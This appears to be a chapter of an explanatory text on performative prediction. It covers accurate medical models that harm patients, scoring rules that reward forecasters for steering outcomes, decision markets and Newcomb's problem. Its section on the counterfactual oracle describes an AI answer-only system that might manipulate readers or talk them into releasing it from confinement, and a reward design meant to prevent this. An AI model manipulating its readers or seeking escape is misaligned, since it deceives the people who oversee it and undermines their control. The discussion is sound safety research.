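The simulation compared a policy that gives places first to people at the highest risk, as in Flanders, with one based on an Austrian plan, which favors people at medium risk. The actual rate of long-term unemployment was 43.6 percent for women and 39.7 percent for men. If each person got the best available program, the overall rate would fall to 38.6 percent under either policy. The gap between women and men would be 3.2 points under the Flemish policy and 3.4 under the Austrian one. Choosing programs by their estimated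 effect on each person, instead of at random, accounted for about 1.5 points of the reduction, or about 3.7 points with programs five times as large.

These estimated gains are probably too high. The simulation ignores uncertainty in the individual estimates, and a rule that picks the program with the highest estimated benefit for each person will often pick one whose estimate is too high by chance. The assumption that programs work as well as before is also doubtful when they grow fivefold. If a course mainly helps its graduates take jobs that other people would have got, it does less good as more people attend. The assumption about common causes is more plausible than usual, because the files describe the caseworkers and record their view of each client's prospects. But a caseworker may still have noticed something in an interview and not recorded it.

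### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

Hospitals often check only that a model still predicts well once doctors use it, rather than estimating what would happen without the action. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model can pass this check and still harm patients.

In their example, a medical center wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because the treatment has side effects. It decides to keep treating those who are likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows. Patients with fast-growing tumors generally die sooner, but their tumors also respond better to radiotherapy. The center therefore stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy helps and continues treating those it doesn't help.

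Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumors and survive six months with probability 0.7, with or without radiotherapy. The others survive with probability 0.5 if they get it and 0.3 if they don't. Under the new policy, deaths rise from 40 to 50 percent. The AUC, the usual measure of how well a model separates survivors from patients who die, is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.70, making the model look better, because the patients with the worse forecasts now die more often.

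Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens in a simple setting, where the center used to treat everyone or no one and now treats only one of two groups. Since treatment changes for only one group, the AUC rises if the groups' outcomes move apart and falls if they move together. They can move apart because the group with good prospects does even better or because the group with bad prospects does even worse. Someone who knows the old policy and which group now gets the treatment can work out which happened, but the AUC alone is not enough. In simulations limited to treatments that help on average, the researchers found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects.

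The AUC can also fall because people acted on a forecast and prevented outbreaks. Suppose the probability of a severe outbreak is 0.8 in crowded districts and 0.2 elsewhere, there are equally many districts of each kind, and nobody has ever imposed restrictions. A model that distinguishes crowded districts from the others has an AUC of 0.8. If the officer now imposes restrictions in the crowded districts and lowers their probability to 0.2, the AUC falls to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. A ministry that judged the model by its AUC would then withdraw it, even though restrictions based on its forecasts had prevented most of the severe outbreaks.

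*Calibration* is a different test of accuracy. A model is calibrated if the outcome occurs in about 30 percent of the patients to whom it gives a probability of 0.3, and the same holds for every other probability. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to patients. If 30 percent of patients with a forecast of 0.3 died before and 30 percent die now, and the same is true at every other level, the total number of deaths among similar patients has not changed. (A forecast that allows for its own influence can still do some good, because it becomes correct only once people use it.) American and European regulators nonetheless plan to monitor medical models mainly by their predictive performance.

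### Withholding the action or withholding the forecast

An officer can learn the no-action forecast by doing nothing in some randomly chosen outbreaks. Because the choice is random, the outbreaks she leaves alone are about as severe, on average, as the others. The New York experiment with financial-aid reminders worked this way. Leaving a student without an extra text message does little harm, but if the probabilities are 0.8 without action and 0.2 with it, each outbreak the officer leaves alone adds 40 to her expected loss.

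She can reduce this loss by randomizing only where the options look nearly equal. For the mild outbreaks in the table, both options have an expected loss of 30, so choosing by coin flip adds no expected loss. But she will learn little about grave outbreaks, where leaving one alone adds 20 to the expected loss. Zezulka and Genin recommend designing policies from the start with some randomization of this kind, so that later analysts can evaluate them.

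A trial can instead withhold the *forecast*. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend choosing at random which doctors or other caregivers see a model's predictions and comparing how their patients fare. This shows whether using the model helps. Suppose officers without a forecast restrict half the time, and officers who read a forecast of 0.8 always restrict. If the probability of a severe outbreak is 0.5 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, and the average losses are 60 and 40, the forecast reduces the average loss by 20 per outbreak.

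But the 0.5 from the first group is the unread forecast, and anyone who mistook it for the no-action forecast would undervalue restrictions. If restrictions cost 35 instead of 20, their true net gain over doing nothing would be 100 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 35 = 25. With 0.5 in place of 0.8, the net gain would appear to be −5.

### The counterfactual oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make withholding forecasts part of how a forecaster earns its reward. Their *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. If it earns reward whenever its answers come true, it may earn the most by giving answers that make themselves true or that manipulate their readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst case, in which some answer would persuade its readers to release the system from confinement, and release would bring it the highest possible reward.

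Their *counterfactual oracle* gets a reward only on rounds when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. After each question, there is a small probability that a random device hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close its answer was. On all other rounds, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

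Let *o* be the answer, *F* the quantity in question, *E* an erasure and *S* the payment. The oracle's expected reward is

P(*E*) × E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*].

The probability of erasure is fixed, so the best answer depends only on the second factor. If *S* is a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average score to an honest estimate, the best answer is the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads *o*. An unread *o* cannot change that value, so the oracle has one best answer, however strongly people would react to reading it.

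Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a prediction, the company earned 70 percent of what it would have earned anyway, plus 60 percent of the predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network learned only from erased rounds, and its error on those rounds fell to zero. On the other rounds its predictions stayed too low, as intended. A forecaster who wanted the public prediction to come true would have announced 10.5 for the same company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

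In the officer's example, this oracle learns the unread forecast of 0.5, not the no-action forecast of 0.8. She could make the two forecasts equal by promising to do nothing whenever an erasure occurs, but then each erasure would withhold the action as well as the forecast. If 1 percent of rounds are erasures, this raises her average loss per outbreak by 0.4 compared with always restricting.

The oracle's answer can still depend on what people read in earlier rounds, even though it is independent of what they read in the same round. Suppose a few years of warnings convince the officer that restrictions are generally worthwhile, and she begins to impose them even when she gets no forecast. The oracle's answer then gradually falls to 0.2, and following it would be the same mistake as following the as-usual forecast.

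The design also has practical limits. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if 1 percent of rounds are erasures, it needs about 10,000 questions to get 100 training examples. An automatic system must measure the outcome, and the oracle must have no way to tamper with the measurement. Some questions require people to act during an erasure. As Armstrong and O'Rourke note, an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment works only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden.

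They also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle's best answer would then take into account people reading the second one's answer, which would bring back the influence the design was meant to remove. The same thing can happen even if everyone follows the rules, when several groups run their own oracles and hide answers at different times.

The bank with three correct forecasts fails with probability 0.1 if its depositors read no forecast, because they stay calm. Suppose two oracles forecast its failure, each forecast has a 1 percent chance of being erased before anyone reads it, and depositors react to one published forecast just as they would to two that agree. When the first oracle's forecast is erased, depositors nearly always still read the second's. If both oracles start by announcing 0.8, depositors panic and the bank fails with probability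 0.9, so each oracle learns from its erased rounds to announce about 0.89. Each correctly predicts what happens when nobody reads its own forecast, and together they keep the panic going. If both used the same random device, so that their forecasts were always erased together, each would learn to announce 0.1, but rival forecasters would have to agree to this arrangement.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model that the oracle uses for planning, so people can read every answer. But each answer then depends entirely on how well the model represents a world in which nobody reads it, and there are no real erasures to check it against.

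### Testing whether a forecast changes its outcome

Forecasters may not know whether their forecasts influence outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* describes a test in which the forecaster announces a high or low prediction at random. Without randomization, a competent forecaster would give high forecasts to dangerous cases, so outcomes would differ even if the forecasts had no influence. If the outcomes of the two randomized groups differ by more than chance would explain, the prediction must have caused the difference.

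The paper also estimates how many cases this takes. If the outcome has probability *a* after one prediction and *b* after the other, the number needed in each group is about

3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²],

where 3.84 is the level the test statistic must exceed for significance at the 5 percent level. For the officer who restricts only after a high forecast, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, and the formula gives about 6 outbreaks per group. Now suppose a high forecast only raises her chance of restricting from 50 to 60 percent. The probabilities are 0.5 and 0.44, and she needs about 530 per group. Even these numbers are too low for a reliable test, because they make the *average* result just significant, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. To detect it four times out of five takes roughly twice as many cases.

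The paper uses "regions of indistinguishability" to mean the effects that are too small to detect with a given number of cases. Its one study with real data shows how large these regions can be. A Japanese fashion website had placed recommended items at random on the left, center or right of the page, and the researchers treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. They found an effect in the data for men but not for women. The effect for men was so small that they detected it in only about half of random samples of 100,000 cases. An item's position is not much like a forecast, so the study is better evidence about the sample sizes needed than about forecasting.

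A negative result is also hard to interpret because the test pools all cases. If a high forecast raises the risk in some districts and lowers it equally in others, the effects cancel out. Announcing random predictions during a real epidemic is also hard to justify. Officers will ignore the predictions if they know the numbers are random, and otherwise they may fail to respond to a serious outbreak because the random number was low.

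Hiding honest forecasts at random avoids the deception, and it can sometimes also reveal the no-action forecast if someone records how often the officer acts. In the trial above, reading the forecast raised her rate of restricting from 0.5 to 1 and lowered the probability of a severe outbreak from 0.5 to 0.2. Restricting therefore lowered the probability by 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If she had never restricted, the probability would have been 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, which is the correct no-action forecast.

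This calculation assumes that the forecast affects the outbreak only through her decision, and that restrictions work as well in outbreaks where the forecast changes her decision as in the others. The second assumption fails when outbreaks are a mix of grave and mild. Suppose officers without a forecast decide as in the table, and officers with one always restrict. The probability of a severe outbreak falls from 0.41 to 0.3, so restricting seems to lower it by 0.22, and the no-action forecast comes out at 0.52 instead of 0.6. It is too low because the forecast mostly changes decisions about mild outbreaks, where restrictions do less good.

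## Paying for honest forecasts that decide what is done

Forecasters who know what would happen without restrictions may still have a reason to misreport it to the officer, depending on how she pays them. The standard way to reward honesty is a proper scoring rule, such as the counterfactual oracle's, under which no report earns more on average than an honest one. If every other report earns less, the rule is *strictly* proper. These rules suit forecasts of rain, because a forecast can't affect whether it rains. Boeken and colleagues point out that a 1956 paper on scoring rules explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying him could influence the event.

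### What the Brier score rewards

The best-known strictly proper rule, the Brier score, charges the forecaster the squared difference between his forecast *F* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is *p*, his expected loss is

*p*(1 − *F*)² + (1 − *p*)*F*² = (*F* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The term (*F* − *p*)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero when the report is honest. The term *p*(1 − *p*) measures how uncertain the event is, and it is largest when *p* is one half. A rain forecaster cannot change this second term. If *p* is 0.6, he expects to lose 0.24 by reporting 0.6, 0.25 by reporting 0.5 and 0.40 by reporting 1.

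A forecaster who influences an event can also reduce the uncertainty about it. Suppose the event has probability 0.3 + 0.5*F* after a forecast of *F*. The only fixed point is 0.6, where his expected loss under squared error is 0.24. If he reports 1 instead, the probability rises to 0.8 and his expected loss falls to 0.20, of which 0.04 comes from misreporting and 0.16 from the remaining uncertainty. His expected loss after any forecast is 0.3 − 0.1*F*, so raising the forecast always reduces it, and he does best by reporting 1 even though that forecast is wrong by 0.2.

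The score does not depend on whether the more predictable event is a good one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without the extra care and 20 percent with it. No forecast is correct for these patients, but a forecast of exactly 70 percent has the lowest expected loss, 0.13. It is also the highest forecast that does not trigger the extra care, so the forecast with the best score leaves their risk of death at 90 percent.

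*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* retells an extreme case of this from Abram Demski's short story about a machine called the Predict-O-Matic. One character keeps thinking of Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, because such a predictable outcome would keep prediction error low.

### How far the best report lies from the truth

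With the Brier score, a little calculus gives the size of the distortion. Let *s* be the slope of the response function at the forecaster's best report, and suppose this report is strictly between 0 and 1. Then

*F* − *p* = *s*(*F* − 0.5).

The best report is accurate only if the forecast has no marginal influence (*s* = 0) or the report is one half. Otherwise, it is further from one half than the true probability when the response is self-fulfilling, and closer to one half when the response is self-defeating. For example, if the probability is 0.48 + 0.2*F*, the honest forecast is again 0.6, but the best report is about 0.63 and makes the true probability about 0.61.

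Other scoring rules have the same defect. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for every strictly proper rule and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function with no other fixed point under which a different report has a higher expected score. The response function can even be flatter than the diagonal, so that changing the forecast changes the actual probability by a smaller amount. If the response function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the probability that a best report strictly between 0 and 1 is also a fixed point is zero, because that requires a coincidence such as *s* = 0.

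The distortion also has limits. For the Brier score with two outcomes, if the slope never exceeds *s* in size, the best report is wrong by at most *s*/2. If *s* is below 1, the report is at most *s*/(2(1 − *s*)) away from the fixed point. A slope of 0.5 allows an error of up to 0.25 and a distance of up to 0.5. In simulations with straight-line responses, the worst cases reached these limits for slopes up to 0.5. For steeper slopes the largest error shrank, because a forecast cannot exceed 1 and the true probability rises most of the way with it.

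Oesterheld and colleagues then simulated forecasts over five outcomes, with 948 randomly generated linear responses. The distance between the best report and the truth (the square root of the summed squared errors) averaged 0.10, and its distance to the fixed point averaged 0.15. Nobody knows whether real response functions resemble these toy models, but the simulations show that the errors need not be negligible.

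With two outcomes, a scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if its penalty for misreporting grows exponentially with the probability of one of the outcomes, which leaves the forecaster little to gain from shifting the event. But the stakes then become very uneven. To keep the error below 0.01 when the slope might be 0.5, an exponential rule has to penalize a small misreport near 2/3 about 4,000 times as much as an equal one near 1/2, so a forecaster would have almost no reason to take care near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule this accurate has stakes that vary exponentially, and that with three or more outcomes no proper scoring rule can push the error below a limit that grows with the forecaster's influence.

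Even an almost perfectly honest forecaster may prefer one fixed point to another. In the bank example, where forecasts of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would each be correct, an exponential rule whose stakes rise with the probability of failure would favor 0.9. One whose stakes fall as that probability rises would favor 0.1, so whoever designs the payment also influences whether the bank survives.

The distortion disappears if the forecaster treats the outcome as fixed while choosing what to report. Retraining works this way, and so does a prediction market whose traders are each too small to move the price much. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prices in such a market settle close to a fixed point, though which one depends on where trading starts. In an online post about AI systems that only answer questions, Rubi and Johannes call a system "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its own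 answers. In one design they consider, the system would predict what happens when people read a simpler model's forecast instead of its own. That prediction problem has one answer, but they do not know how to train a system to be consequence-blind.

### The adviser's easier option

If a forecaster predicts the outcome of each option separately, his forecasts no longer affect the outcome once the act is known. But he gains a new way to influence his score, because his forecasts can affect which option he is scored on.

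Suppose an adviser reports the success rates of two projects, A and B, to the principal, who hired him. She takes the project with the higher reported rate and charges him the Brier loss on that project alone. The true rates are 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B. If he reports them honestly, she takes A and he expects to lose 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If he instead reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, she takes B and he expects to lose only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. His lie lowers her chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1. She can't detect it from the results, because his forecast for B is accurate and she never tries A.

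A forecaster can mislead the health officer in the same way. Suppose restrictions lower the probability of a severe outbreak from 0.8 to 0.3, so her expected loss is 80 if she does nothing and 50 if she restricts. The forecaster expects a Brier loss of 0.16 if she does nothing and 0.21 if she restricts. He therefore does better by claiming that the probability would still be 0.7 under restrictions, which makes restrictions look worse than doing nothing.

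Othman and Sandholm, in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), proved that no *symmetric* scoring rule solves this problem if the principal always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule pays for accuracy in the same way whether the outcome is a success or a failure. With two outcomes, the adviser's expected payment for any given report changes in a straight line with the true probability. Under any strictly proper rule, an honest report always earns the highest of these expected payments, so the honest adviser's expected payment, plotted against the true probability, forms a bowl. Symmetry makes the bowl equally high at 0.1 and 0.9, so it is lower everywhere between them, including at 0.6. The adviser would therefore rather have the principal take B.

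An asymmetric rule can remove his reason to steer her toward B, as paying by results does below. But it gives him no reason to be accurate about a project that she will certainly reject, because nothing that happens later depends on whether he was right.

Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility for cases where nobody knows how the decision-maker will react to the forecasts. No ordinary scoring rule is proper for every possible reaction, even if the forecasts influence the outcome only through her choice. For example, she might take the less predictable option whenever the forecasts are close to correct, and the more predictable one otherwise. The adviser then gains by misreporting even the forecast for the option she takes.

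### Trying every option now and then

The principal can make every report matter by giving every option some chance of being chosen. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), she chooses at random, with any nonzero probabilities, then divides the adviser's score by the probability of the option she took.

Suppose she takes the project with the better report 95 percent of the time and the other project 5 percent of the time. When she takes the unlikely project, she multiplies the adviser's loss by 20. Each project then adds its full Brier loss to the loss he expects, because the large multiplier cancels the small chance of a test. An honest adviser expects to lose 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. If he reports 0.05 for A, he expects to lose about 0.63, and changing her choice does not help him. Chen and colleagues compare her to a teaching assistant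 who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if he might pick any of them and gives more weight to the ones he rarely picks.

They also prove that a decision market needs this randomness to guarantee strict honesty. If one option has no chance of being chosen, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same score from any report, so no scoring rule can make both strictly prefer to report honestly.

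The drawback is that she sometimes takes an option she knows to be worse. In the example, her chance of success is 0.575 instead of 0.6. She can make this gap as small as she likes by choosing B less often, but the payments then become more extreme. If B has a 5 percent chance of being chosen and succeeds after a forecast of 0.1, the adviser loses 16.2. If B has a 1 percent chance of being chosen, he loses 81. Few advisers would accept that gamble, and even one who did might doubt that she would carry out a bad option if it were drawn. Hudson adds that people often don't know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that training a machine this way takes more and more data as the probabilities shrink.

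The health officer leaves some outbreaks alone at random to learn the no-action forecast. She can therefore also use those outbreaks to keep her forecasters honest about that forecast.

### Paying by results

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-regret contracts for principal-expert problems* (2020), instead pay the adviser in proportion to the utility the principal ends up with. If she gives him 1 percent of the value of a success, he expects 0.6 percent of that value when she takes A and 0.1 percent when she takes B. He therefore prefers the better project, as she does, and she never has to take the worse one.

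She learns which project is better, but not how good it is. Reports of 0.9 and 0.2 would lead her to the same project as the true rates and earn him the same pay. The health officer would have the same difficulty. A forecaster who shares her losses has no reason to report the true no-action probability of 0.8 rather than 1, since she will restrict either way. If she believes a report of 1, she will think restrictions are worth 60 when they are worth 40, and she might pay too much to keep them available.

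Adding a penalty for inaccuracy can make the adviser report honestly on the chosen option. If the principal cares only about success, she can pay him 1 for a success and subtract his Brier loss whether or not the project succeeds. An honest adviser then expects *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² from a project with success rate *p*, which is 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B. He wants her to choose the project more likely to succeed, and he does best by reporting its rate correctly. The 2010 result does not apply to this rule because the rule is not symmetric.

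When the options also differ in cost, a full Brier charge can outweigh the difference in their value to the principal. Boeken and colleagues solve this by scaling down the reward for accuracy. If the principal knows that the expected utilities of any two options differ by more than Δ, she can pay the adviser her utility plus an accuracy bonus of at most Δ. The bonus is then too small to make a worse option attractive, but it still makes an accurate report on the chosen option strictly best. In the example the gap is 0.5, so a bonus of up to 0.4 is safe.

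To use this method, she has to know the size of the gap before she hears the forecasts, and she may need advice because the options look close. If she misjudges the gap, an adviser might steer her to a worse option to earn the bonus, but she would lose at most Δ.

All these payments require her to say what each outcome is worth to her. Hudson objects that this is often hard, and that it fails when the outcome changes what she values or her ability to report it. The objection is especially strong for a public official, whose forecasters would have to be paid according to some agreed measure of illness, deaths and money. People who disagree about that measure would also disagree about what to pay the forecasters for.

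### Two advisers in competition

Hudson's own method leaves the principal's values out of the payment and adds a second adviser. Each adviser receives the other's loss minus his own on the project the principal chooses. If both are honest, both receive zero whichever project she chooses. An uncertain project raises both their losses equally, so neither gains by steering her to a predictable one.

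She also needs a rule for conflicting reports. One option is to believe the more favorable report on each project. Suppose one adviser understates A as 0.05 while the other honestly reports 0.6. She still takes A, and the first adviser expects to pay the second about 0.30, the square of his error. If he instead overstates B as 0.9, she takes B, and he expects to pay 0.64. In an equilibrium, no adviser can gain by changing only his own report. Hudson proves that honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium and that the principal takes the best option in every equilibrium. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this. Instead of believing the more favorable report, the principal could also pick one adviser at random and follow him.

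The competition still leaves the forecast for the rejected option largely untested. Both forecasters could report a no-action probability of 0.7 when it is 0.8 and lose nothing, because the officer restricts anyway. She could fix this by sometimes choosing at random among the options she finds acceptable, and unlike in Chen and colleagues' method, she would never have to take a disastrous one. But if she finds leaving an outbreak alone unacceptable, she still has no guarantee of an honest no-action forecast.

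A more serious limitation is that the proofs assume all the advisers know the true probabilities. Real advisers know different things, and an adviser who knows less may have to guess what his rival knows. Hudson tested the idea on neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, training some to compete and others only to predict well. The networks trained without competition steered the choice toward predictable actions, so they became more accurate about the actions taken but less accurate about the actions overall. The simulated user's utility stopped improving early. With competition, utility kept rising, even when the rival predictions differed slightly. Competition also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. However, the differences between rivals came from random changes to a single network, which is a much milder disagreement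 than experts with separate evidence would have.

### Charging only for error

Since the adviser gains by seeking out events with a small *p*(1 − *p*), the principal could refund that part of his loss and charge him only (*F* − *p*)². She doesn't know *p*, but Boeken and colleagues show that she can estimate the charge without bias if she sees several outcomes after the same forecast. If an option succeeds at a rate *r* in *n* independent trials, she charges

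(*r* − *F*)² − *r*(1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1).

Suppose the adviser reports 0.6 for A, and A succeeds in 7 of 10 trials. The charge is 0.01 − 0.023, about −0.013, so he receives a little money. Over many such series, the charge averages zero if the forecast is accurate and more than zero if it is not. The estimate needs at least two trials of an option and can be very noisy, but the noise does not change his average charge.

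This method also fixes the problem with the single forecast at the start of the section. When the probability is 0.3 + 0.5*F*, only a report of 0.6 has an expected charge of zero. In the bank example, which has three correct forecasts, the forecaster would have no reason to prefer one over another.

With the two projects, the adviser no longer gains by getting B chosen, but he doesn't lose by it either, because his expected charge is still zero if he understates A and is accurate about B. An adviser with some other interest in B could therefore mislead the principal with no expected charge. The method also needs repeated cases in which people react to the forecast in the same way, so it suits a hospital or a job center better than an officer facing one epidemic.

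### Markets that choose

Instead of hiring advisers, the principal can let anyone bet. In a *decision market*, traders forecast the outcome of each option, and she chooses based on the final prices. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such markets in 1999. He later extended the idea to *futarchy*, a form of government in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and markets select the policies expected to raise it.

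Hanson suggested running a separate market for each option and cancelling all bets on the options not taken. Chen and colleagues show how a trader could exploit this. In their example, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher market forecast of being profitable. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader to arrive agrees about wind but knows that the true probability for solar is 1/3. The market pays traders for how much they improve the previous forecast. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, the solar bets are cancelled, and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and her correction earns her an expected 2/9. She therefore gains by misleading the company into the worse investment.

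Random choice with reweighted payments removes this incentive, with the drawbacks already described. It guarantees honesty only for traders who consider one trade at a time. Someone who can trade again may still profit by misleading the others and then correcting the price. The reweighting also makes it harder to run the market with ordinary securities, which pay a fixed amount if an event occurs. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes securities that give traders the same expected payoffs as the reweighted scores, though the distribution of actual payoffs may differ. Because the organizer may owe very large sums after an unlikely choice, *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) adds an insurance scheme that passes this risk to a third party.

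Having many small traders would also weaken the incentive to steer the decision, since none of them could expect to change it alone. But traders can move prices with false news as well as with money. On the American betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on a senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 after an unknown firm published an apparently fake poll showing her losing to a musician. The price was back at 70 by the end of the day. A dip like that costs some traders money in an ordinary market, but if a decision market closed before the price recovered, it could change what the government does.

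### What a no-action price means

Even honest traders may give the officer the wrong number. A bet in the do-nothing market counts only if she does nothing, so traders will estimate how often outbreaks become severe *among those she leaves alone*. This is a probability conditional on her choice, but she needs the probability under an intervention on that choice.

In the earlier example, officers restricted mostly in grave outbreaks. If traders cannot tell grave outbreaks from mild ones, the prices will match the raw records, 0.36 for doing nothing and 0.46 for restricting, instead of the correct 0.6 and 0.3. In other cases the no-action price could be too high, for instance if officers fail to act mainly when an outbreak has already overwhelmed them.

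The error can persist even after the officer follows the market. Suppose she sees these prices and stops restricting. She now leaves grave outbreaks alone too, so the no-action price rises to 0.6, which is correct. But nobody can win or lose money on restrictions any more, so their price can stay at 0.46. With the burden of 20 added, the loss from restricting still appears to be 66, against 60 for doing nothing, so she keeps doing nothing and loses an extra 10 per outbreak.

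A better scoring rule cannot correct this, because the market paid traders to answer a question whose honest answer was 0.36. Boeken and colleagues state that an agent who chooses by comparing forecasts for each option needs forecasts of what her acts would cause. Their theorems for such an agent assume that nothing influences both the act and the outcome, in which case the two kinds of probability are equal. A decision market comes close to meeting this assumption if the officer decides by the closing prices alone. Earlier prices can still mislead, because traders know that she will do nothing only if reassuring news arrives before the close.

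If she also wants to use her own knowledge, she can base the probabilities of her random choice on it and divide each payment by the probability of the choice she made. If she had a 10 percent chance of leaving a grave outbreak alone and did so, it would count ten times. A mild one left alone with a 90 percent chance would count about 1.1 times. This has the same effect as the weighting that corrected the old records, and it makes both prices correct. It works only if she reports the probabilities truthfully and leaves some grave outbreaks alone.

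## Predictors who have already predicted the choice

The no-action price misled the officer because the traders left out a cause of her choice. In Newcomb's problem, probabilities conditional on the chooser's act differ from probabilities under an intervention even if she knows exactly how everything works. Decision theorists disagree about which she should use.

### The two boxes

A participant sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone, or both. Before she began to deliberate, a predictor examined her and guessed what she would do. He put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. She knows all this and that he is usually right, but she doesn't know what he predicted, and nothing she does now can change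 what is in the box.

The physicist William Newcomb thought of the problem in 1960 but never published it. Wolpert and Benford (2010) report in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that he said he would take just the opaque box, since he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969. He found that people divided almost evenly, and that many on each side thought the other was being silly.

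The two sides follow different formulas, which Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets side by side. Let *s* be a state of the world that the agent cannot influence, and *u*(*s*, *a*) the value of act *a* in that state. Each theory recommends the act with the highest total, summed over all the states:

- EDT: *V*(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*s*, *a*)
- CDT: *U*(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × *u*(*s*, *a*)

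The formulas differ only in whether the probability of the state is conditional on the act. CDT still counts an act's effects, because a state includes how the world would respond to each act. In the outbreak, one state is "severe if she does nothing, not severe if she restricts".

In Newcomb's problem there are two states, since the million is either there or not. If the predictor is right with probability *R*, whichever choice people make, the values under EDT are:

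- one box: 1,000,000*R*
- both boxes: 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *R*)

If the predictor's accuracy *R* is 0.9, the expected value of taking one box is $900,000 and that of taking both is $101,000. One box is better whenever *R* is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. Under CDT, if *m* is her probability that the million is there, one box is worth $1,000,000*m* and both are worth $1,000,000*m* + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *m* is, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect which choice is better.

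### What causes what

With a public forecast, the causes form a chain:

forecast → act → outcome

In Newcomb's problem, something about the agent influences both the prediction and the act:

prediction ← something about the agent → act

The common cause of the prediction and the choice might be the chooser's education, the state of her brain or the way she reasons about such problems. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and she then chooses which boxes to take. Neither the prediction nor the choice can influence the other, because the prediction came first and she doesn't know what it was.

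The two theories agree about the public forecast if the chain is complete. The officer has already read the forecast, so she learns nothing new about it from deciding to restrict. Any remaining connection between her act and the outcome is the effect of the act. In general, the theories agree whenever the act gives no evidence about the state beyond what the agent already knows, because P(*s* | *a*) then equals P(*s*). They also recommend the same act when the evidence is too weak to matter, as when the predictor's accuracy is below 0.5005.

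The officer could also face a Newcomb problem. Suppose that restrictions still cost 20 but lower the probability of a severe outbreak by only 0.1. A ministry has already chosen which districts will get a medical team next week, picking those whose officers it predicted would restrict. It predicts correctly for 90 percent of officers who restrict and 90 percent of those who don't, and it is keeping the list secret. With a team, the probability of a severe outbreak is 0.2 if the officer does nothing and 0.1 if she restricts. Without one, the figures are 0.8 and 0.7.

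An officer who follows EDT reasons that if she does nothing, the ministry probably foresaw it and is sending no team. The probability of a severe outbreak given that she does nothing is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Given that she restricts, it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16. Her expected losses are 74 and 36, so restricting seems to reduce her expected loss by 38.

An officer who follows CDT holds the ministry's list fixed. If she thinks a team is as likely as not, the probability is 0.5 if she does nothing and 0.4 if she restricts. Restricting saves 10 and costs 20, a net loss of 10. The loss would be the same however likely she thought the team was.

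"Compared with doing nothing" therefore means different things to the two officers. The officer who follows EDT takes doing nothing as evidence that the team is absent and evaluates it on that basis, while the officer who follows CDT evaluates it with whatever team is already on the list. The CDT officer therefore needs the no-action forecast, which is 0.5 here, and the EDT officer would want 0.74 from her forecasters.

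### Why the one-boxers are rich

The best argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up with more money. With a 90 percent accurate predictor, they average nearly nine times as much as people who take both. Even with a 51 percent accurate predictor, they average $510,000, compared with $491,000 for people who take both. According to this argument, anyone who cares only about money should want to be in the richer group and can join it by leaving the transparent box.

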